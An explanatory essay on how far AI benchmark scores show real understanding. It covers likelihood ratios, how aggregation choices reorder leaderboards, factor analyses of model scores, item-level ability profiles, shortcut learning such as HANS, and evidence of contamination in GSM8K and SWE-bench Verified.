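In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. Its developers called it useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and said that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Without separate measures of the two, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the problem or reasoned badly.

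A benchmark may be valid even if its developers offered no evidence of validity, but its users have no way of knowing. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024, so its percentages may not apply to the tests in today's product announcements.

### How weak is weak evidence?

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable a result is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing any score you think there is a 0.30 probability that a model understands chemistry. If it does, it has a 0.9 probability of a high score. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.6, because it might have seen the questions in training or learned a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a high score would be only weak evidence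 that the model understands chemistry.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 300 that understand chemistry, 270 get a high score, as do 420 of the 700 that don't. So 690 models get a high score, and 270 of them understand chemistry (270/690 = 0.39). The high score therefore raises the probability that this model understands chemistry only from 0.30 to 0.39.

Luck has almost nothing to do with this. A model that guesses at random among four options can expect about 250 right answers out of 1,000 and has practically no chance of getting 900. Adding more items would make luck even less important, but it would not change the 0.6, because a model with a good shortcut would keep doing well on items of the same kind, however many there were.

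Educational testers use a similar pair of numbers for single questions, as Jo and Wilson (2026) explain in *Position*. The *slip* probability is the chance that someone with the necessary skills gets the question wrong, and the *guess* probability is the chance that someone without them gets it right, by luck or a shortcut. The likelihood ratio of a right answer is (1 − slip)/guess. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.6, it is again 1.5. Eliminating slips would raise it only to 1.67, whereas cutting the guess probability to 0.1 would raise it to 9. A test designer who wants strong evidence of understanding should therefore worry mostly about how a model without it could answer correctly.

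Suppose the 690 high scorers take a second test, in which the familiar-looking answer to each problem is wrong. A model that understands chemistry passes with probability 0.8 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.1, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Of the 270 models that understand, 216 pass. Of the 420 that don't, 42 pass. The probability that a model that passed both tests understands chemistry is therefore 216/258, or 0.84. The second test is harder even for models that understand, but passing it is much stronger evidence than passing the first because models that don't understand fail it 90% of the time.

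Ten ordinary benchmarks may not have the same effect, because one shortcut or one set of web pages may help with all of them. If their ratios could be multiplied, ten high scores with a ratio of 1.5 each would give about 58 and raise belief from 0.30 to 0.96. But multiplying is valid only if a high score on one benchmark makes a high score on the next no more likely, both among models that understand chemistry and among models that don't. Suppose a model that did well on the first benchmark has a 0.98 probability of doing well on a similar second one if it understands chemistry, and 0.95 if it doesn't. The first high score raises belief from 0.30 to 0.39, and the second raises it only to 0.40.

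Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a large public leaderboard with the statistical models that psychologists use to explain many scores by a few underlying abilities. One factor dominated, and it mostly tracked model size. Larger models may well understand more, so this isn't evidence against understanding, but ten high scores may largely reflect the same thing, the model's size. Kearns suggests that many flawed benchmarks could together give a good estimate, because errors tend to cancel across many measurements. This works for errors that differ between benchmarks, but averaging doesn't remove a flaw that they all share.

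### When a low score misleads

On the same invented numbers, a low score is stronger evidence against understanding than a high score is for it. Only 30 of the 300 models that understand chemistry get a low score, compared with 280 of the 700 that don't, so a low score lowers the probability that a model understands chemistry from 0.30 to 0.10. This assumes that models that understand chemistry rarely score low for other reasons.

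Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. If a strict formatting rule causes many competent models to fail, so that 90 of the 300 get a low score, a low score reduces the belief that a model is competent only to 0.24. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about people. If pupils often misread the questions on a mathematics test, their low scores no longer show that they are bad at mathematics.

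A model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark because it formatted the answer wrongly. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured formats such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs. According to Jo and Wilson, scores can also depend on the phrasing of the question, the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, and any instructions or conversation that come before the question. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, and random errors cancel over many items. But an awkward instruction at the top of every question pushes all the answers in the same direction, so a longer test doesn't cancel the error.

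Some recent models can adjust how much computation they use on a problem, and a wrong answer after little computation is weaker evidence of inability than one after a lot. Jo and Wilson suggest recording the amount of computation, measured for instance by the length of the written reasoning, and analysing it together with the answers.

A model may be able to do a task but rarely do it. Bean and colleagues cite repeated trials by Phuong and others in which the best results came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. Those rare successes matter when assessing whether a model could ever do something dangerous, but someone who needs a reliable assistant should care more about the usual failures.

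The distinction between competence and performance is also easy to abuse, since anyone can defend a favourite model by blaming the prompt. Cronbach and Meehl argued that someone who claims a test reflects a construct can't keep making that claim when the results repeatedly contradict it. The fair way to use the distinction is to name the suspected obstacle, remove it and test again. The format was to blame if the model gets the puzzles right once it can answer in plain words, but not if it still gets them wrong.

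### Is prediction enough?

This concern with constructs may seem unnecessary. A company that wants a model to sort customers' emails can test several on last month's emails and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes, without asking whether it understands complaints. The psychologist Anne Anastasi made a similar argument about human tests, writing that to claim a test measures anything beyond its specific criterion is "pure speculation". The history of AI gives the objection some support. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes how modern systems became capable mainly through experiment and the pursuit of better performance, with theory far behind.

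Cronbach and Meehl replied to Anastasi that an inference from a whole pattern of correlations is more than speculation. They also argued, against psychologists who wanted only to list what each test predicts, that people who use tests often have to make predictions about situations for which nobody has data. A school counsellor who knows only that test X predicts sweating after a failed exam can't say how a student will cope with leaving home, but knowing that X measures anxiety would at least allow an informed guess, because a great deal is known about anxious people. Nguyen makes the related point that the known regularities of deep learning mostly hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them, whereas the law of gravity covers both a falling apple and the Moon.

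Kearns provides some direct evidence that constructs help with prediction. Kearns's model separates capabilities from both the size of a language model and the errors in its benchmark scores. Its capability estimates predicted results on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than those of an existing method that made this separation less carefully. Freiesleben defends talk of capabilities on similar grounds, arguing that it is useful for describing and predicting what models do, whether or not a capability is a real thing inside them.

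The objection therefore holds for the company as long as next month's emails resemble last month's. For new kinds of cases, the company needs some idea of what produces the scores, though this need not be understanding. A statistical factor might predict the results just as well. Anyone who instead says that a model understands chemistry should be able to name a problem unlike those in the benchmark that they expect the model to solve, and to say what they would conclude if it failed.

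## What an average hides, what it preserves, and how to break it down

An accurate average can still be a poor guide to particular cases. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the results down, they found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

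The score also depends on whose faces are in the test. If a test contained only these two groups, in equal numbers, the system would score 82.4%. With nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman, the same system would score 95.8%.

Language models can have equally uneven results. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks whose developers all say they test reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason in steps, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on the science test GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The average, 56.2%, suggests a mediocre reasoner and hides the fact that the model did very well on one test and failed most of another.

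Burnell and colleagues complain that outsiders usually can't break down an average because developers rarely publish the result for each item. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They want developers to publish every system's result on every item, along with labels for features that might matter, such as the item's topic. They also want benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and an explanation of how any average was calculated.

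Results on individual test items can change a practical decision. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the system, but the missed cancers are a reason to use both.

Breaking results down requires someone to label the items, and choosing useful labels takes expertise. Small groups of items can also make a model look weak on a topic by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each chemistry question correctly, and a tester sorts 1,000 questions into 50 topics of 20. By luck alone, the model will score 75% or lower on about two of the topics. Burnell and colleagues recommend using many varied items, choosing the important features in advance where possible,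 and allowing for the number of comparisons. A tester who finds a weak topic can also write new questions on it to check whether the model still does poorly.

### How the weights pick the winner

Averages can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose a benchmark has 800 items that ask for facts and 200 that ask what causes what:

| | Recall (800 items) | Causal (200 items) | Average over items | Average over tasks |
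|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 82% | 77.5% |

Model A gets 760 + 80 = 840 items right and Model B gets 680 + 140 = 820, so A wins by two points if the publisher averages over items. If the publisher averages the two task scores instead, B wins by ten. The item average gives recall 80% of the weight, while the task average gives it 50%. The models tie when recall has 75% of the weight, so the publisher's choice of weights determines which model wins.

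Weighting every task equally is also a choice about what matters. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has one on understanding sports and another on causal reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average treats them as equally important. Weighting every item equally is no better if there are 800 recall items only because they are easy to write. Anyone who wants to know how well the models handle causes can ignore both averages and compare their scores on that skill, 40% and 70%.

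A publisher could try to avoid the problem by disregarding the size of the scores and counting only which model does better on each task. HELM, a large evaluation of language models, ranks models by how often each one beats another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This means that a famous result about voting, Arrow's impossibility theorem, applies to it. With at least three models and three tasks, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

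- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Counting wins violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example in which nine tasks rank three models, here called X, Y and Z, and a fourth model, W, then joins:

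| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order once W has joined |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first, X beats Y on six tasks and Z on four, for ten wins. Y beats X on three tasks and Z on seven, so the two models tie. When W is added, Y beats it on all nine tasks but X beats it on only six. Y now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither X nor Y has changed. (Zhang and Hardt print a total of 17 for X, but these rankings give 16.) W ranks directly behind Y on every task, as a slightly weaker version of Y might, so a developer could in principle climb this kind of leaderboard by submitting weaker copies of its own model.

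Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but they have a similar weakness. Suppose the 200 causal items given to Models A and B have four options each, and someone replaces the correct answers to 160 of them with random letters. Both models would get about 25% on those 160 items, so their causal scores would fall to about 28% and 34%. B would still be better on causal items and A on recall, but the task averages would now be 61.5% for A and 59.5% for B, so A would rank first. The random letters shrank the gap between the models on causal items, which gave the recall items more influence over the result.

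Zhang and Hardt estimated how far irrelevant changes like these could move models in 18 sets of benchmark results, seven from benchmarks that averaged scores and eleven from benchmarks that combined rankings. They found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks within a benchmark, the more the overall ranking could move. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the weights can't affect the overall ranking, but any one task would produce the same ranking. A benchmark covers more when its tasks produce different rankings, but its overall ranking then depends on the weights. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most disruptive changes, so their results show how fragile a ranking can be but probably overstate how much it would move in ordinary use.

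### The case for a single number

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models, so an average score loses less information than the examples above suggest.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analyses scores from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Eight of the twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming and similar skills. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require tools. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons, so some models appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks was positively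 correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79.

Factor analysis is a statistical method used to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. It works on the common variance, the part of the differences between models that shows up on several benchmarks rather than one. When Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Zhu had chosen a rule in advance for how many factors to keep, and it supported only one. Under that rule, the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, even though developers designed them to measure something closer to real work.

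A single number also makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is S-shaped and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4 should score about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%. A computer program finds the values of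 C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 scores in the dataset. Two models need not share a benchmark as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

The formula fit the data well for its simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted on average for 81% of the variation. The capability numbers also agreed closely with an independent measure of progress based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete.

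The exceptions show what the single number leaves out. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Because their method uses one average per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence, even though no model's answers would have changed.

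Zhu tested whether one number is enough by hiding the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained about 81%. This improvement was small but clearly greater than chance would explain, and it was similar for the eight other benchmarks. However, it depended on the prediction method. Methods that add up weighted inputs, which made the best predictions, did better with three factors, while methods based on decision trees did better with the single average. The twelve benchmarks therefore probably contain a little information that one number misses.

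The case for aggregate scores is strong for tracking progress over several years or shortlisting models, but weaker for close comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 still rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. The proportion is higher among models with similar overall scores.

### Why the common factor need not be understanding

Scores that rise and fall together probably have some cause in common, but factor analysis can't identify it. In a group of children aged five to twelve, height, vocabulary and running speed would all be correlated because they all increase with age. A factor analysis would find one strong factor behind them, but it couldn't show that the factor was age.

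For AI models, the release date plays a similar role. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that the release date could predict, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of this fall is very uncertain, and there may have been no fall at all. The date stands in for newer training data and better training methods, and Zhu stresses that much of what it predicts is real progress. But a customer choosing between two models from the same month needs to know how they differ apart from that general trend.

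In the earlier generation of models that Kearns studied, the dominant factor tracked model size instead. It accounted for 72% of the common variance across 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Size explained almost half the variation in this factor. When Kearns added size to the statistical model, the analysis produced two large factors in place of the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a smaller factor with 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had only been a proxy for size.

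Kearns's comparisons point to another explanation. Before adding size, Kearns transformed the scores so that differences near 100% count for more. Apart from an adjustment for guessing, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. With the transformation but without size, the shares were already 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation, not the addition of size, broke up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

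The predictive advantage of Kearns's model is also uncertain. Its average error on hidden tasks was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the older method, but it did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhu cites two other studies of language models, one that found three factors and one that found eight. The number of abilities a factor analysis finds evidently depends heavily on the choice of models, tasks and statistical rules.

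Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share equally, and better statistics can't fix this. Suppose every model on a leaderboard fails every question about planning an experiment. Their scores on those questions are identical, so the questions can't affect the factor, and the model that scores highest on the factor is as bad at planning experiments as the one that scores lowest. Likewise, the factor won't reveal a shortcut that every model relies on to the same extent.

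Models' benchmark scores will have a strong common factor if the models differ in how much they understand and understanding helps on every benchmark. They will probably have one too if larger and newer models have only memorised more text and picked up more shortcuts. A common factor is about equally likely in both cases, so finding one is hardly evidence either way.

### Rating the items

An ability profile gives a model a separate level for each ability instead of one overall score. To produce one, Zhou and colleagues first rate the demands of each test item on 18 scales. These include 11 for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention and working out what other people think, and five for areas of knowledge, such as natural science.

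The other two cover features that make an item harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. *Atypicality* is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. *Volume* is how much work the item contains. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though none of the ten requires better arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, for instance from a list of options.

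Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and every level has a written description and three example items. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues based this pattern on the education levels at which people learn various subjects, and extended it to the other scales without testing it on people.

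One of their illustrations doesn't fit it. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this might be level 4 for reasoning about other minds, yet most five-year-olds get it right. The levels may still put items in a sensible order, but a 4 on one scale may not be as hard as a 4 on another.

GPT-4o gave 289,944 ratings to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. That is far more than people could have managed, since a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. To check these ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 items, with three people on each item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The check would be more convincing if the raters had been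 outsiders, since the team wrote the scales.

The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. A test of logical reasoning should have items at many levels of logical reasoning and require little of any other ability. By the team's thresholds, none of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements for the abilities it was meant to measure, which counts against their construct validity. For example, MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its items differed mostly in how much searching through text they required. The thresholds (an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on the intended scale) are somewhat arbitrary, so a benchmark that narrowly failed may still be useful.

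### Reading a level off a success curve

Once the items have ratings, a model's results on them give its profile. To find a model's level on the scale for knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues select the items at each level for which natural science is the highest-rated demand or tied for highest. They plot the share of these items the model got right against the level, then fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's level is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

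For Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, that point is 4.3. The model has an even chance on items at level 4.3 and a better chance on easier ones, though it may still fail some of those.

The level's advantage over an average is that it doesn't depend on the mix of items. Llama got 62% of the selected natural science items right. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest ones, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but the share it got right at each level would stay the same, and so would its level of 4.3. A model's level also depends only on its own results, whereas a factor in a factor analysis can change whenever someone adds other models to the data.

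Companies often publish radar charts that seem to show a model's abilities in several areas. As Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to their article, these charts usually plot the average score in each area, so they have the same weakness as any other average. A model that scores 70% on logic tests and 50% on science tests may have done better on logic only because the logic tests were easier.

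The DeepSeek model's profile helps explain its four different reasoning scores. Its levels are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K item requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, so the model's score of 90.5% is unsurprising. Many OlymMATH Hard items are at level 4 and some are at level 5, where the model's chances are about even or worse on several scales at once. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. A developer could respond by improving the model's scientific knowledge, but that would do little for its score on OlymMATH Hard.

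Zhou and colleagues produced profiles for 15 models and found that levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out their reasoning had higher levels in quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, in working out what other people think. A single overall score would combine the improvements from size with those from reasoning training.

### Predicting success on new items

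A good account of a model's abilities should predict which new items it will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple program for each model to estimate its chance of success on an item from the item's ratings alone. They judged the estimates by AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

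An aggregate score, used as a forecast, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives every item the same chance of success. The program based on ratings averaged about 0.84 on new items from tasks it had seen, 0.81 when the team held back whole tasks, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further behind on new benchmarks. This suggests the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another, while the language model relied more on features of particular tests.

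Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 means the program puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, the best result for any single model, which was measured on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.882 also doesn't mean 88% of the predictions were correct.

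The predictions are better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles. The program learned directly from each model's results on thousands of rated items and did not use the model's 18 levels. Someone with only those levels might predict less well.

The method is also limited to text, and the team left out tasks with long answers or several correct ones. The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and the strongest of them got many of the hardest items right. Their levels on some scales are above 5, where there are no items. To draw the curves that far, the team assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight in the fit. The method needs harder items to measure the best models of late 2026 well.

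Zhou and colleagues also chose scales for abilities that people can recognise and tell apart, and they don't assume that models' abilities divide up in the same way. In their data, the ratings for learning and abstraction were so closely correlated with those for logical reasoning and for critical thinking that the items often can't separate these abilities. A model's failures may also depend on a feature of the items that none of the 18 scales describes.

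On the ability account of understanding, a profile is much better evidence than an average because it shows what kinds of problems a model can solve and how demanding they are. It is weaker evidence if understanding requires a grasp of causes or the right internal representations. A model with a level of 4.3 in logical reasoning gets about half the items at that level right, but it could do so by reasoning or by remembering. The atypicality scale is meant to help distinguish these, but its ratings are only GPT-4o's estimates of how unusual each item is, and nobody compared the items with the models' training data.

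## Right answers from memory or shortcuts

A model that has memorised an item can get it right without the ability the item is meant to test. If the training data included the question about the Earth's atmosphere and its answer, B, a model could reply "B" without knowing anything about gases. Relying on memory is legitimate in itself, since people also have to remember that air is mostly nitrogen. But that fact, unlike the letter B, helps with many other questions.

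A model may also use a shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answers in a particular benchmark. If the writers of the chemistry questions tended to make the correct option the longest, a model could learn to pick the longest option. Chemists rely on patterns too, but theirs come from chemistry and so hold for questions other people write.

Finally, developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark, by training it on thousands of questions in the same style or by releasing whichever version scores best. Training on such questions can teach the model real chemistry, and a tester can find out how much by asking for the same knowledge in another format. If the improvement disappears, the model had mostly learned the format.

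Testers need different checks for memory, shortcuts and tuning. For example, new questions expose memorised answers, but a model that picks the longest option will do just as well on new questions by the same writers.

### From Clever Hans to HANS

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, and found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who did. Questioners who knew the answer moved slightly, without realising it, when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping.

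Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in 2019. An image classifier that was good at recognising horses relied partly on a photographer's copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. When they removed the tag, the classifier stopped labelling the picture "horse", and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the test score did not reveal that the classifier relied on the tag.

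*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for shortcuts in programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." A program could get this right just by checking that every word of the first sentence appears in the second. But the same rule would wrongly conclude that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge."

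The rule gave the right answer for 89% (2,158 of 2,419) of the training examples it applied to in MNLI, a large dataset that developers used to train such programs. BERT, one of the best language models at the time, scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test. To find out whether BERT and three other programs relied on word overlap, McCoy and colleagues created a dataset called HANS by writing 30 sentence templates and filling in each one 1,000 times. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the rest.

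All four programs were nearly perfect on pairs where the word-overlap rule works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails, although guessing would have given them 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap two people, as when "The judge called the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists who took part of the test averaged 97%. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether the rule worked or failed, so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

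McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the 392,702 already in the training data. After this BERT did very well on HANS, but its score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Anyone who saw only the ordinary scores would have thought the two versions almost identical. The extra training could also replace one shortcut with another. In one trial, the team left passive sentences where the conclusion does follow out of the added pairs, and BERT then got every one of those wrong. It had probably learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

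Today's language models can easily tell who paid whom in a sentence. But a high score on HANS is now poor evidence of this, because its sentences have been online since 2019 and models may have trained on them.

Some shortcuts let a program answer correctly without using the whole question. Programs have done far better than chance on sentence-pair tests when given only the second sentence, and some models can answer questions about an image without being given the image.

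### How testers look for contamination

Researchers can detect contamination by searching the training data for test items. Few outsiders have access to those data, so outsiders usually search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared web searches with signs of memorisation in models' behaviour. It estimates that, on MMLU's science, technology and mathematics questions, web searches missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation. Nobody can check that estimate without the training data, but a web search will miss private or deleted copies.

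Testers can also hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, some commercial models could guess a hidden *wrong* option in a multiple-choice question. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but usually can't tell which wrong ones the writer chose. *DVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that check chip designs, similarly hid 120 passages from its own task descriptions and asked four models to restore them. The models rarely did so, which the paper takes as a sign of low contamination. However, it counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a model that remembered a passage with one word changed, or one that remembered a solution but not the wording of the task.

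For programming tasks, testers can compare a model's solution with the original programmer's. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, reports little resemblance between the two. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still remember where the fault was and write its own repair. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will be the same every time, but a one-line repair with only one sensible form will also be the same every time, even if the model hasn't memorised it.

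Knowledge that looks like memory of a test may be more general. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a finding that models could recall file paths from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up to 76% of the time, and file paths from outside the benchmark up to 53% of the time. Only the difference between the two figures suggests special familiarity with SWE-bench.

Another approach is to test a model only on items written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, for instance, groups its programming problems by date. Using only newer items rules out exact copies in the training data, but a new problem may closely resemble an old one, and the newer problems may simply be harder. The items also stop being new once developers train the next model. Landgrebe and Smith mention a review of 55 studies that concluded no existing method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

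### A twin for GSM8K

A tester can avoid some of these problems by writing a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems without help from language models, then had others solve each problem without seeing the intended answer. They discarded problems on which the answers disagreed. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks and became GSM1k.

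A fall in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the team compared the difficulty of the two tests. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both tests.

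Some later models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap appeared across nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or none. Even the models with large gaps could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k, so its GSM8K score exaggerated its ability. It still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

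To see whether memorised items caused the gap, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that gave the text a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used artificial training data, which may have taught it the steps of GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems but had almost no gap. Contamination therefore doesn't always inflate a score, and developers can inflate scores in other ways, such as collecting similar problems or choosing the version of a model that does best on the test.

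The leading models may have had no gap because their developers were more careful to remove test items from the training data, or because the models were good enough to answer correctly without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

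A twin test allows the same shortcuts as the original. GSM1k's problems are written in the same style as GSM8K's and also have whole-number answers, so a shortcut that relies on either feature would work on both tests. If a model scores equally well on the two, it didn't depend on having seen the particular items, but it may still do poorly on altered versions of the problems or on other kinds of mathematics.

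### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best recent evidence on contamination comes from programming. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. In 2024, OpenAI had human experts select 500 of these tasks to make SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) urged developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

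OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never gave. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact fix, including line numbers.

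The two problems make each other worse. One task needed an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from memory: an option with this name was added in about version 4.1 of the software. A programmer who didn't know that could write a working repair and still fail. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. However, it published only striking examples of contamination, with no estimate of how many tasks were affected.

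*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides such an estimate. Human experts revealed each task to a model a little at a time and noted any correct details it produced too early. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of leakage. This figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knew the project well might also do. The stronger evidence is that models recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

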